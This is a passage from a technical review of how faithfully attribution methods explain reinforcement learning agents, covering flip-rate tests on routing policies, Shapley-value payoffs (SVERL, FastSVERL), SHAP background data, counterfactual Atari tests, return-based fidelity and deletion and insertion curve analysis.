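Both methods rank the customers A, B, C, with identical totals. The first attributes 57% of the decision to capacity, and the second attributes 57% to time windows. A test that perturbs whole customers will give both methods the same score, even if it continues through the entire list. To tell the methods apart, the test would have to perturb the demands and the time windows separately.

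A test that stops after one to three customers also misses everything further down the ranking. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) defines *feature agreement* as the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Suppose two explanations rank the same three customers first, in the same order, and rank the other 47 in opposite orders. They have perfect feature agreement for the top three and identical deletion scores up to k = 3, but the correlation between their full rankings is −0.66.

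Those lower-ranked customers can matter. In *Constraint-Anchored Attribution*, Afifi kept the top-ranked customers, masked the rest and counted how many were needed to preserve the policy's choice under small random changes to the problem. The search succeeded in 40 of 64 cases. The median number needed was two, but the mean was five and one case needed 24.

Two methods with equal average scores may succeed on different decisions. If each method flips 48% of decisions, the two sets of flipped decisions could be identical or have no overlap.

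Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, ran into a similar limit with text classifiers. In 84% to 90% of texts, the decision stayed the same whether they removed the item with the highest attention weight or a random one. They suspect that texts often contain several sentences that are each enough to support the decision, like the two sensors in the braking example. So they also removed items in ranked order until the decision changed and counted how many it took. Doing this for routes would test more of the ranking, but it still would not separate the constraint families if each step perturbed a whole customer.

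### How often an untrained policy flips

A flip rate of 47% sounds high, but it needs something to compare it with. Afifi repeated the gradient test on policies with random weights. Unlike the randomisation check on the Atari agents, this compares the test scores instead of the maps:

| Encoder | flip@1, trained | flip@1, random | Ratio | Δlogp@1, trained | Δlogp@1, random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
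| ATT | 0.47 | 0.27 | about 1.7 | 6.18 | 0.01 |
| UNIMP | 0.49 | 0.12 | about 4.2 | 7.65 | −0.32 |
| UNIMPMOE | 0.47 | 0.14 | about 3.5 | 7.28 | −0.40 |

ATT and UNIMPMOE have the same raw flip rate after training, but a random ATT network flips about twice as often as a random UNIMPMOE network. Afifi concludes that the ATT explanations partly reflect the network's design rather than what it learned.

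The log-probabilities suggest a less worrying interpretation. The random ATT policy changes its choice in 27% of decisions, but the average log-probability of the original choice barely moves, as we would expect if its options were almost tied and a tiny disturbance could reorder them. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) similarly links flip rates to the number of near-tied decisions. A trained policy has clearer preferences, so we can't subtract 27 points from its 47% flip rate and attribute the rest to learning. But the control does show that a raw flip rate depends on both the quality of the explanation and how easily the policy's choice changes.

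The same problem affects comparisons between the trained policies. UNIMP with Recourse has the highest flip rate, but it has a feasible alternative to its choice in 86% of decisions, against 75% for UNIMP with Hard-Mask. A decision with only one feasible option can't flip unless the perturbation makes another option feasible. If none of those decisions flipped, the rates among the remaining ones would be about 60% for Recourse and 62% for Hard-Mask, so Recourse would no longer lead. The same would happen with UNIMPMOE, where the rates would be 59% and 61%.

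### Methods missing from the comparison

All three methods work backwards through the network. Afifi did not test Shapley sampling or occlusion, so the tie doesn't show whether those methods would score higher or which family they would identify. Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026) use a kind of perturbation on routing policies in *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*. They replace the encoder's representation of the current or starting stop with an average one and measure the drop in the next stop's probability. They use this to study how the policies work rather than to compare attribution methods.

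Routing would be a good place to try Shapley values, because the players could be constraint families instead of customers. With four families, exact values would need only 16 versions of each problem. Masking a family would mean removing those constraints from the problem. *RouteFinder* turns off time windows by letting every customer accept deliveries at any time, and trains a single policy on problems with and without them, so masking the time windows would still give that policy a kind of problem it was trained on.

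## Shapley values defined for agents, and how accurately they can be estimated

If constraint families are the players sharing credit for a routing decision, we must still choose the payoff they divide. The Shapley formula can divide any payoff, and an agent has several: the action it takes, the reward that follows, and the reward that it or an observer predicts. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) argued that earlier work had confused these payoffs, and introduced the SVERL framework (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning) to separate them. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) developed the framework in full.

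### Behaviour, outcome and prediction

For an agent in state s, let C be a set of known features. Beechey and colleagues define three payoffs:

behaviour(C) = the average probability of action a over the visited states that match s on the features in C

outcome(C) = the expected return from s if the agent acts on only the features in C whenever it is in s, and on the full state everywhere else

prediction(C) = the average predicted return over the visited states that match s on the features in C

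The return is the total future reward. The averages weight each state by how often the agent visits it. In the second definition, acting on the features in C means choosing each action with the probability that behaviour(C) gives it. If actions are continuous, such as steering angles, the average action replaces the probability.

Of all the policies that use only the features in C, behaviour(C) has the smallest mean squared difference from the agent's real action probabilities, which justifies its definition mathematically. For outcome(C), the agent's actions change only in s, so any change in return comes from the information missing there. The 2023 paper also defines a global version, which hides the feature in every state.

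### One gridworld, three answers

One of the paper's examples is a grid with four squares and a goal. Squares 2, 3 and 4 and the goal form a column from bottom to top, and square 1 is to the left of square 2. The agent starts on square 1 or 2 with equal probability and observes its x and y coordinates. Each action gives a reward of −1, including moves into a wall, which leave the agent where it is. Reaching the goal gives +10. The best policy is to go East from square 1 and North from the others.

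Half the runs skip square 1, so the agent spends 1/7 of its time there and 2/7 on each of the other squares. When the agent is on square 1 and knows only x, it can tell that it is there, and it goes East. If it knows only y, it could be on square 1 or 2, and it goes East with probability 1/3. If it knows neither, the probability is 1/7. In these three cases it needs an average of 1, 3 and 7 attempts to leave the square, so its expected return is 6, 4 and 0, respectively.

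Beechey and colleagues calculated the outcome rows below. The other rows come from applying their definitions to the same grid, with the true returns as the predictions.

| Square and payoff | Neither known | x known | y known | Both known | Shapley value of x | Shapley value of y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, behaviour (East) | 0.14 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| 1, outcome | 0 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
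| 1, prediction | 7.71 | 6 | 6.67 | 6 | −1.19 | −0.52 |
| 2, behaviour (North) | 0.86 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.24 | −0.10 |
| 2, outcome | 6.83 | 7 | 6.5 | 7 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| 2, prediction | 7.71 | 8 | 6.67 | 7 | 0.31 | −1.02 |

On square 1, x has eight times as much influence as y on the choice of action, but only twice as much on the return. Both coordinates lower the predicted return, because knowing them places the agent on the square furthest from the goal. On square 2, x has the larger Shapley value for the choice of action and the return, but y has more than three times as much influence as x on the predicted return. A deletion test that ranked features by absolute Shapley value would therefore mask x first or y first depending on which of these quantities was used as the payoff, even though all of the values are exact.

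### What earlier SHAP explanations explained

Several earlier studies, including work on power grids and traffic signals, applied SHAP to an agent's value function. Beechey and colleagues show that the results can mislead if read as reasons for the agent's actions. In another of their grids, North is the best action on every square and gives a return of 8 from the bottom row and 9 from the top row. The predicted return is 8.5 when the agent's position is unknown. Learning that the agent is in the bottom row lowers this to 8, so the row coordinate, y, gets a Shapley value of −0.5. But hiding y would not change the agent's action or its return, so y's Shapley values for behaviour and outcome are both 0.

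A feature can also affect the outcome while having a prediction value of 0. In their Tic-Tac-Toe example, a perfect agent plays a perfect opponent, so every game ends in a draw and the predicted return is always 0. All nine squares therefore get a prediction value of 0, even when the opponent has two marks in a line and the agent must block. The outcome values correctly highlight those two marks, because an agent that could not see them might lose.

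Other studies applied SHAP to the action itself. This makes sense for a steering angle, but not for a numbered list of unrelated actions. If 0 means left, 1 means fire and 2 means right, the average of left and right is fire. This problem appears in *ReShap*, where one surrogate predicts the action's number and rounds it to the nearest whole number. It earned almost no reward in RoadRunner, an Atari game with 18 actions. SVERL avoids the problem by averaging the probability of each action separately.

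The 2023 paper calls the earlier uses of Shapley values "incorrect or incomplete". The 2025 paper is fairer because it treats most of them as special cases that answer a narrower question, assuming that features are independent. SHAP values for a value function can describe that function correctly, but it is a mistake to present them as an explanation of what the agent does or how well it performs.

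### Fixed values or averages over visited states

The choice of payoff still leaves open how to hide a feature. Suppose the agent is on square 1 and x is hidden. There are three common ways to work out the probability that it goes East:

| Replacement for x | Probability of East | What the result measures | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed value, here the x of square 2 | 0 | The policy's response to one particular change | One policy run per set of known features |
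| Values of x from all visited states | 1/7 | The policy's average response when x varies independently of y | One run per set for each sampled value |
| Values of x from visited states with the same y | 1/3 | How well y alone predicts the action | A model or large record of which states occur together |

Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional average. They point out that an agent can't be expected to treat a fixed placeholder as missing information unless it was trained with that placeholder. The conditional average also avoids the impossible states that can come from drawing values independently. If the agent is on square 1 and y is hidden, 4/7 of those draws would put it directly above square 1, where the grid has no squares.

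However, it can also give credit to a feature that the policy ignores, as in the two-sensor example. Their main example is a self-driving vehicle that follows the arrows on road signs. The sign at the first junction points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, and the sign at the second points left and gives 2 miles. Either the arrow or the distance identifies the junction, so each gets 0.25 for the decision to turn right at the first, even though the vehicle does not use the distance. Drawing the hidden values independently would give the arrow 0.5 and the distance 0.

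Beechey and colleagues reply that features with no effect are rare, because neural networks usually make some use of every input. This defence is weak, because the conditional average could also give half the credit to a feature with only a tiny effect. Their objection to impossible states is stronger. The conditional average suits someone who wants to know which information is enough to predict the agent's action, rather than which inputs the network uses.

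Exact conditional values also require a lot of computation, because every set of features needs its own average over the states. The largest example in the 2025 paper is a Minesweeper game on a 4-by-4 board, with 16 features and about 175,000 states. Calculating one explanation directly would involve about 11.5 billion combinations of feature sets and states, and the paper describes this game as at the limit of what is feasible.

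### FastSVERL learns the values

Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, replace most of this calculation with trained neural networks. Their method, FastSVERL, explains behaviour in two stages:

1. A first network learns the payoffs. It receives a visited state with some features replaced by a placeholder, and tries to predict the policy's action probabilities for the full state. Different states can look identical once features are hidden, so the best prediction is the average over them, which is behaviour(C).
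2. A second network learns the Shapley values. It outputs one number per feature, and training pushes the numbers for the features in C to add up to behaviour(C) minus the payoff with nothing known. The training samples the sets in proportion to KernelSHAP's weights. A final step divides any remaining gap equally among the features, so that the total is exact.

The first network learns what the placeholder means during training, so the placeholder is not a problem here. Once trained, the second network can explain any state in a single pass. Predictions can be explained in the same way.

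Shapley values for outcomes are harder to estimate, because each combination of a state and a set of known features defines a slightly different policy, and the return of each policy has to be estimated. FastSVERL trains one value network for all of these policies, which takes the state being explained and the set of known features as extra inputs. The network can learn from new games played under the altered policies or from recorded games.

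Beechey and Şimşek compared the results with exact values on a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, which has 8 features and 53 states. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the behaviour payoffs, the outcome payoffs and the outcome Shapley values. Networks trained on approximate payoffs were less accurate than networks trained on exact ones, because errors carried over from one stage to the next.

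An error below 0.01 is hard to judge without knowing the size of the true values. If each of the eight features contributed 0.1, a network that always returned 0 would have a mean squared error of 0.01. Likewise, when the explanation networks were trained alongside an agent, the error was low at the start because the untrained agent's predictions barely depended on its inputs and the untrained explanation network returned values near 0.

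An explanation can match the exact Shapley values and still be unfaithful, because estimation error doesn't measure whether those values, as defined, reflect what the policy uses. In the road-sign example, the vehicle ignores the distance, yet the exact conditional value of the distance is 0.25, so an estimate of 0.25 has no error.

### Old data and changing policies

FastSVERL's averages should cover the states that the current policy visits, but a user may have only recordings made by older policies. Beechey and Şimşek therefore weight each recorded state by

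(probability of the recorded action under the current policy) / (its probability under the old policy)

In the small Mastermind game, this reduced the error of the behaviour payoffs, but training on fresh data from the current policy was still more accurate.

The weights compare only the probabilities of actions, so they can't correct for how often each policy visits a state. Suppose an old policy chose left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2 in a state, and the current policy does the reverse. The weights are 0.25 for left and 4 for right, and their average under the old policy is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 4 = 1. On average, the state counts as much as it did before weighting, even if the current policy hardly ever visits it. The measured improvement may have come from actions that the old policies almost never took, since a limited recording can miss the few samples with very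 large weights.

FastSVERL keeps updating its networks as the agent learns, so that they follow the changing policy. With one or two explanation updates per policy update, the error rose sharply when the agent's play suddenly improved, but with 10 or 50 it stayed fairly low throughout.

Beechey and Şimşek also tried removing the first network. At each training step, they drew one visited state that matched the known features and used the policy's action probability there as a noisy substitute for the average. This halved the total training time and was as accurate as training on exact payoffs. The method should be harder to use in large games, where a recording may contain no other state that matches on many features.

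They also ran the two-network method on versions of Mastermind with 24 to 36 features, the largest with at least 280 billion states. Training time hardly grew with the size of the game, but exact values were infeasible to compute, so the accuracy of the estimates is unknown. A low training loss for the second network shows only that it fits the first network's approximations.

Under the conditional definition, an empty row can be relevant. In exact calculations for a small version of the game, Beechey and colleagues found that an empty row had a large positive value because it showed that the game had just begun. In one explanation for the largest game, the rows for unused guesses got values near 0. Beechey and Şimşek take some reassurance from this, but those values could be correct or wrong.

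### How much background data SHAP needs

Most users run the standard SHAP software, which fills in hidden features from a sample of recorded states called the background data. Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues tested how the size of this sample affects KernelSHAP in *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They recorded ten episodes each for Lunar Lander and five simulated robots, all with continuous actions. They reduced each task's recordings to between 1 and 100 background points, either by random sampling or by using the centres of clusters of similar states. They computed SHAP values for 1,000 states and compared them with KernelSHAP values based on 1,000 background points.

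The error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√N for N randomly sampled points, as it would for an ordinary average. Clustering usually gave smaller errors. The table shows the errors for ten points according to their fitted curves, in standard deviations of the agent's actions:

| Task | Features | Simultaneous actions | Error, sampled | Error, clustered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
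| Swimmer | 8 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Ant | 27 | 8 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Engelhardt and colleagues conclude that five or more background points are enough, because the error is then well below the normal variation in the SHAP values. Only the results for a single background point clearly differed from the others. Using a single point means replacing each hidden feature with a fixed value, so this result is further evidence that the choice between a fixed value and an average matters. Clustering took seconds or minutes, while computing the SHAP values could take hours.

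The reference values in this study were also estimates. They came from the same method, which fills in hidden features without regard to the known ones, so any error caused by impossible combinations would affect both sets of values and the comparison would not reveal it. Clustering can also add unrealistic inputs, such as a Lunar Lander cluster centre with a leg that is 40% in contact with the ground. The study shows that KernelSHAP's estimates are stable with a small background sample, but not how close they are to exact Shapley values of either kind.

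### Does SHAP importance predict lost performance?

A robot that moves several joints at once has a separate set of SHAP values for each joint. Engelhardt and colleagues combine them into one importance score per feature:

importance of j = the average over actions i of (mean |φ_ji| / σ_i)

Here φ_ji is the SHAP value of feature j for action i, and σ_i is the standard deviation of that action, which prevents joints with a large range of movement from dominating. The absolute values are needed because positive and negative contributions can cancel out. Beechey and colleagues proved that they always do in SVERL, where a feature's behaviour values average exactly 0 over the states the agent visits.

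Engelhardt and colleagues then fixed one feature at its average value, let the agent play 100 episodes and recorded the return. If importance predicts lost performance, importance and return should have a strong negative correlation. The correlation was −0.91 for Swimmer, −0.83 for Lunar Lander, −0.69 for Walker2d, −0.56 for Ant and −0.53 for HalfCheetah, but only −0.04 for Hopper.

Hopper is a one-legged robot that easily falls over. Holding any of its 11 features constant ruined its performance, whatever the feature's importance. The researchers also trained new Hopper agents without one of the features, and most reached a return of around 3,000 or more, compared with 3,660 for the original agent. The original agent therefore depended on features that the task did not strictly require.

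In the other tasks too, some features with low importance were essential for keeping the robot upright. SVERL's distinction between behaviour and outcome can explain this. The SHAP values described changes in the actions, whereas the test measured the return, and a small change in an action can make a robot fall. Engelhardt and colleagues mention the return as an alternative payoff but did not use it because of the computation required. They also replaced each hidden feature with a fixed value, so some of the loss in return may have come from unfamiliar inputs.

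Testing features one at a time missed some of their combined effects, since hiding several features that each mattered little alone often caused a complete breakdown. Average returns could also be misleading. Without the angle of its front segment, the Swimmer agent did well in some episodes and stopped moving in others, depending on whether it guessed correctly which side the segment was on.

Engelhardt and colleagues also warn against reading too much into sudden changes in SHAP values over time. When one of Swimmer's rotors reversed direction, the SHAP value of an important velocity feature went from strongly positive to strongly negative. The feature was about as influential as before, and its SHAP value changed sign because the action had changed.

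### Surrogate agreement in ReShap

*ReShap* defines "fidelity" as the share of states in which the surrogate and the original policy choose the same action. On Atari, this can be high for trivial reasons. Like the Ms. Pac-Man agent that never varied its action, a RoadRunner agent chose the same action in all 278,159 recorded states. A decision tree with no splits can match either agent 100% of the time. Another Ms. Pac-Man agent, which did vary its actions, is a better example. One branch of a simplified tree for this agent matched its action in 75,899 of 76,141 states, or 99.7%.

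These agreement rates do not measure the fidelity of the SHAP attributions, because the surrogates learn only from the recorded states and actions. Replacing every SHAP value with a random number would leave them unchanged. On Atari, the surrogates' inputs are 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen, so even a perfect surrogate would not show which pixels mattered.

Agreement with an agent's actions does not reliably predict performance either. For one Lunar Lander agent, a decision tree matched 78.0% of the actions but earned only 45.6% of the agent's return, while logistic regression matched 73.0% and earned 198.4%.

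## Testing explanations by changing the game or measuring the score

Masking tests freeze the game in one state and often give the network inputs that never occur in play. Researchers have also tested explanations by changing the game, by measuring how much reward the agent loses as it keeps playing, and by studying systems whose workings they already know.

### Turning a saliency map into a testable claim

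Atrey and colleagues first surveyed how other researchers had used saliency maps. They searched 90 papers and found 46 claims based on these maps in 11 of them. In all 46, the researchers treated the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also suggested what the agent had learned or why it acted as it did. One of the three claims with further evidence was that a Pac-Man agent had memorised its route. The researchers who made this claim placed an extra pellet beside the route, and the agent went past without eating it.

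To make such claims testable, Atrey and colleagues write them in a fixed form:

{objects} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {a representation}, resulting in {a behaviour}

For Breakout, the reasoning is that the salient bricks mean the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and that it therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards the tunnel.

They then changed the game with ToyBox, a set of rewritten Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object. The game draws the new screen itself, so it is a proper game screen, unlike one with a black patch. A good change also leaves the concept under test intact. For example, mirroring the wall preserves the tunnel, but teleporting the player may alter several relevant things.

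The agents were actor-critics trained on Breakout and on Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. For each altered game, the researchers made gradient maps, blur-based maps and object maps. Object maps measure the effect of painting over a whole object in the background colour.

### Moving the tunnel

In Breakout, researchers shifted the bricks sideways while keeping the tunnel's shape. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the tunnel should have stayed about equally bright in the saliency map, but it became dimmer when they moved it left and brighter when they moved it right. To check whether this was because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern did not return. The brightness evidently depended on where the tunnel was.

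This result is evidence against the general claim about tunnels, but not necessarily against the map, because an attribution covers only one state. If the network responds to objects on one side of the screen, a faithful map should be bright there and dim elsewhere. Even an agent that aims at tunnels might depend less on a tunnel the ball can't easily reach. Recording where the agent sent the ball would have tested the claim more directly.

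Sarpong and Commey similarly distinguish attributions from causal effects. An attribution divides up one prediction relative to a reference, whereas a causal effect is how the prediction would change if someone altered a feature from outside. They consider confusing the two a major source of misinterpretation.

### Changing the score and the enemies

In Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's own character. The game is deterministic, so the agent might have been using the score as a timetable that told it which move came next. Atrey and colleagues tested this by changing the displayed score in four ways:

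- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number every 5 to 20 steps
- fixing it at one number for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down

Every change affected how much reward the agent collected over 1,000 steps, usually because the agent died early. The score stayed about as bright in the maps as before, so its brightness did not indicate how much a given change would hurt the agent's play. But the maps correctly showed that the agent depended on the score, which is surprising because a human player could ignore it.

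For the object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. The paper's main text reports that all but one of these correlations are statistically insignificant, but its appendix lists all but the fixed score's as significant. All of them are weak, since even a correlation of 0.27 accounts for only about 7% of the variation. Some of the correlation may also be artificial, because when an agent died early, the researchers set its saliency to zero and carried its last reward forward, which could make the two quantities move together.

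The last hypothesis was that the agent recognises nearby enemies and avoids them, so enemies should become brighter in the object maps as they approach. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, an enemy's distance had no consistent relationship with its brightness. Moving enemies closer or further away also had no detectable effect, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.04.

Atrey and colleagues report the same for blur-based maps, but their figures are less clear-cut. In ordinary play, all five enemies were brighter when closer, with correlations between distance and brightness from −0.19 to −0.32. For the enemy with the most data, moving it closer also made it slightly brighter (correlation −0.13, p = 0.01). One such result among five enemies is only suggestive, but the data don't support a firm conclusion that distance has no effect.

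They conclude that saliency maps are good for exploring ideas about an agent but cannot establish them. That seems right for claims about tunnels and enemies. But their experiments do not rank attribution methods, and each requires a game that can be edited and a person to think of a hypothesis to test.

### Measuring the lost reward

Return-based fidelity does give each explanation a score. The survey by Cheng and colleagues defines it as the difference in the agent's performance before and after perturbing a fixed number of the pixels, states or training examples that the explanation marks as critical:

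fidelity = (return of the original agent) − (return after the perturbation)

A larger drop is better. In the reverse test, researchers perturb the parts marked as unimportant, which should make little difference. Helmboldt's Breakout test applied this approach to saliency maps by blackening pixels while the agent played.

Many studies apply the idea to time steps instead of input features. Their explanations identify the moments that mattered most in a game, but not what on the screen mattered then. *RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) trains a second network to replace as many of the agent's actions as possible with random ones while keeping the total reward high. The critical steps are those at which this network keeps the agent's own action.

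To test such an explanation, they find the window of l steps with the highest average importance in a game of L steps. They make the agent act at random in that window, then let it finish the game normally. If d is the average change in reward and d_max the largest possible change, the score is

log(d / d_max) − log(l / L)

If random actions in 10% of the steps lower the agent's reward by half of the maximum, the score is log 0.5 − log 0.1 = 1.61, using natural logarithms. If it took random actions in 50% of the steps to lower the reward by the same amount, the score would be 0.

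Across 500 games per task, their method's scores were comparable to those of StateMask, the earlier method that it simplifies. They then tested whether the explanations were useful, by restarting the agent's training partly from the states marked as critical. The table shows the agent's average reward before and after this extra training, with standard deviations:

| Task | Before | Random states | StateMask | *RICE* |
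| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 3,559 ± 19 | 3,649 ± 39 | 3,662 ± 20 | 3,664 ± 21 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.36 ± 0.24 | 15.09 ± 0.28 | 16.49 ± 0.46 | 16.56 ± 0.63 |
| Network defence | −23.64 ± 0.27 | −25.94 ± 2.34 | −20.07 ± 1.33 | −20.02 ± 0.32 |
| Autonomous driving | 10.30 ± 2.25 | 11.72 ± 1.77 | 16.28 ± 2.33 | 17.03 ± 1.65 |

Both methods did much better than random states in mining, network defence and driving, but on Hopper the difference is within the noise. The explanations therefore contain useful information about the agent, although usefulness for training differs from fidelity. Cheng, Wu and colleagues note that a state can be critical even when the agent already takes the best action there, in which case further training from that state achieves little.

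### How errors build up over an episode

An agent can lose most of its reward after a small change in behaviour, because one bad action can reduce the rewards from all later steps. Suppose a CartPole agent normally balances the pole for all 500 steps. Masking feature A changes its action in a random 1% of steps, and each of these mistakes makes the pole fall. Masking feature B changes its action in 20% of steps, but the agent always recovers.

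Without A, the average return falls from 500 to about 99. Without B, it stays at 500. B would be 20 times as important as A in a test that counts changed actions, but irrelevant in a test based on return. The return also distinguishes less between features once it has fallen far. If masking A changed 2% of actions instead of 1%, the return would be about 50, so the second percentage point would lower it by only 49 points, compared with 401 for the first.

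Once an action changes, the agent also reaches states that it would not otherwise have visited. The lost reward then depends on how well it acts in them and how heavily the game penalizes mistakes. The return is the right measure for finding out what a robot needs to stay upright. But it is weak evidence of why the agent pushed left at step 40, because that depends on what the network computed then, not on what happened next. The Shapley values for outcomes in the previous section reduce this problem by hiding information only in the state being explained, but they still measure the consequences of the action.

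A small drop in reward is ambiguous too, because the explanation may be poor or the agent may be robust. *MAGIC-MASK* (2025) presents a method for several agents that learn together. It treats a small drop after perturbing the critical steps as a sign of a weak explanation, but later lists smaller drops among its own method's strengths.

The return can even rise. In *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a driving agent that saw only the regions marked as important earned more than the original agent on every map but one. The masks may have removed distractions, as the paper suggests, which would help the agent drive. But a faithful explanation of the original agent should also include any distractions that affected it.

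### Training the agent to play with missing information

An agent may play badly with masked inputs only because those inputs are unfamiliar. *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* (Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta, 2022) avoided this problem by training an agent to play Connect Four with some information missing. In this game, two players drop coloured pieces into a grid and try to get four in a row.

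The agent's input is three grids that mark one player's pieces, the other player's pieces and the empty squares. To hide a piece's colour, the researchers set its entry to 0 in the first two grids. The third grid still shows that the square is taken, so the agent can always make a legal move. During training, they randomly hid the colours of up to half the pieces.

This made the agent weaker. It won 66% of games against a search program that could simulate 1,000 games, while an agent trained on complete boards won 94%.

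They then held a tournament between attribution methods. On each turn, a method ranked the pieces by their importance to the move the agent would make with full information. The agent chose its move after seeing the colours of only the top-ranked half. Each pair of methods played 1,000 games.

Three methods performed best, with similar results: DeepSHAP, guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient method), and a direct search for a small set of pieces that preserves the agent's choice. Plain gradients and LRP did less well, and SmoothGrad did worst, as it had in Helmboldt's Breakout test.

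Wäldchen and colleagues also compared the explanations with a known answer. They collected 500 positions in which the agent was at least 90% sure of a winning move, and treated the three pieces that the move completed as the correct explanation. DeepSHAP, guided backpropagation, plain gradients and LRP all found these pieces far more often than Shapley values estimated by sampling. The researchers suspect that the training caused this. With most of the colours hidden, the right move is often undefined, and the policy's output became essentially random. Sampled Shapley values can therefore be unreliable even on familiar inputs if the agent never learned a sensible response to them.

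The three winning pieces are the correct explanation of the game, but not necessarily of the network. The direct search often picked other pieces that led the agent to the same move. This lowered its score, although those pieces may well have been enough for the network.

### A console whose workings are known

Maier and colleagues built their differentiable Atari console so that researchers could check explanations against a system's true workings. They were following Jonas and Kording, who in 2017 applied standard neuroscience methods to the type of processor the console is based on. Those methods found structure that looked meaningful but did not reveal how the processor was organised.

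Maier and colleagues rebuilt the console in two programming languages so that they could check the versions against each other. On all 64 games, the rebuilt console matched the standard emulator exactly in all 128 bytes of memory over 30 frames and in every pixel over 60 frames after start-up. The comparison covers about a second of each game.

An ordinary program looks up a byte by its address, which gives no gradient. The rebuilt console writes the same lookup as a sum over all the bytes r_i:

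value at address a = Σ 1[i = a] × r_i

The result is exactly r_a, and its gradient is 1 for that byte and 0 for all others. A researcher can chain such steps to trace a pixel back to the bytes of memory or game code that produced it. For yes-or-no decisions in the code, the program uses the exact result when running forwards and the slope of a smoothed version when computing gradients.

In Space Invaders, for example, the joystick moves a cannon by changing its column position, which is a whole number. The ordinary gradient through this number is 0, so a gradient map would wrongly show the joystick having no effect on the screen. Maier and colleagues smoothed the position between neighbouring columns and found that the whole gradient for "right" fell on the cannon. When they worked backwards from a move to the right, they got +35.7 for "right", −35.7 for "left" and 0 for "up" and "down",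 which matches the console's real controls. But because they had smoothed the cannon's position, the gradient could hardly have fallen anywhere else. The result shows that the gradients work as designed, but it doesn't show that an attribution method could discover the controls unaided.

With the console, a researcher can find out whether a byte affects a pixel by changing the byte and running the program. But knowing the mechanism doesn't determine how to divide the credit. If either of two bits is enough to light a pixel and both are set, changing only one has no effect. The researcher still has to choose whether to give each bit half the credit or none, as with the two sensors in the braking example, where the formula was also fully known.

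The console also can't show why a trained agent acts as it does, because it turns joystick movements into screens and the agent's network does the reverse. The console's memory records exactly where every ghost is, but not whether the network used that information. A method could also do well on the console's program and badly on a neural network, since the two compute in very different ways.

As of early December 2026, no follow-up study seems to have scored attribution methods on the console. *XAI-Units* (2025) scores them against specified model behaviours, such as features that interact, features that cancel out and outputs that jump suddenly, but it does not cover reinforcement learning agents.

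## Why the scores tend to favour Shapley-style methods

Shapley-style methods do well in many fidelity tests, but not all. In XRL-Bench, TabularSHAP won seven of the eight masking comparisons but only one of the eight noise comparisons. In Connect Four, DeepSHAP was among the three best methods, while sampled Shapley values often missed the winning pieces. Shapley-style methods tend to score well partly because the areas under deletion and insertion curves add up the same quantities that Shapley values average, and partly because of how researchers set up the tests, especially which mask they choose.

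### The area adds up the gains that Shapley values average

Take an insertion curve for a policy with d features. Write h_0 for the output on the fully masked input, and g_i for the gain from restoring the i-th feature in the ranking, which is the output just after that step minus the output just before it. The trapezoid rule counts half of g_i in the step where it arrives and all of it in the d − i steps that follow. Each step has a width of 1/d, so

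insertion area = h_0 + Σ g_i × (d − i + 1/2)/d

With three features, the weights are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6. Restoring the braking agent's two sensors and then speed gives gains of 4, 0 and 1, so the area is 4 × 5/6 + 1 × 1/6 = 3.5, as before.

A Shapley value is a feature's average gain over all orderings of the features. The area uses the gains from only one ordering, so the two are related but different.

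If the features do not interact, each feature's gain is the same in every order and equals its Shapley value. The area is largest when the biggest gains get the biggest weights, so sorting by Shapley value is optimal. But masking one feature at a time or using IG with the same reference gives the same values, so all three methods tie. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, prove that the Shapley order is also optimal when the output is an increasing function of a sum of separate feature effects, as in a policy that turns a weighted sum of its inputs into the probability of pushing right. Masking one feature at a time finds the best order here too, because the feature that adds most to the sum also lowers the probability most when it is masked.

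Redundant features break the tie. For the braking agent, the Shapley order beats one-at-a-time masking on both insertion and deletion, although it is not the best possible order for insertion. Hama and colleagues give another example where it falls short. Restored alone, three features add 3, 2 and 1 to the output, but the first two overlap, so having both takes away some of the total. If the overlap is 1.5, the Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Masking one feature at a time gives 1.5, 0.5 and 1, which puts the third feature ahead of the second:

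| Order | Insertion area | Deletion area | Insertion minus deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3 (Shapley) | 2.92 | 2.08 | 0.83 |
| 1, 3, 2 (one at a time) | 3.08 | 2.42 | 0.67 |

The Shapley order loses on insertion but wins on deletion and on the difference between the two. Its win on the difference follows from a general rule. Suppose two features at positions p and q in the ranking have an interaction worth c, which affects the output only while both are present. On the insertion curve, c appears when the later feature arrives. On the deletion curve, it disappears when the earlier feature goes. With the same mask for both curves, its contributions are

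to the insertion area: c × (d − max(p, q) + 1/2)/d

to the deletion area: c × (min(p, q) − 1/2)/d

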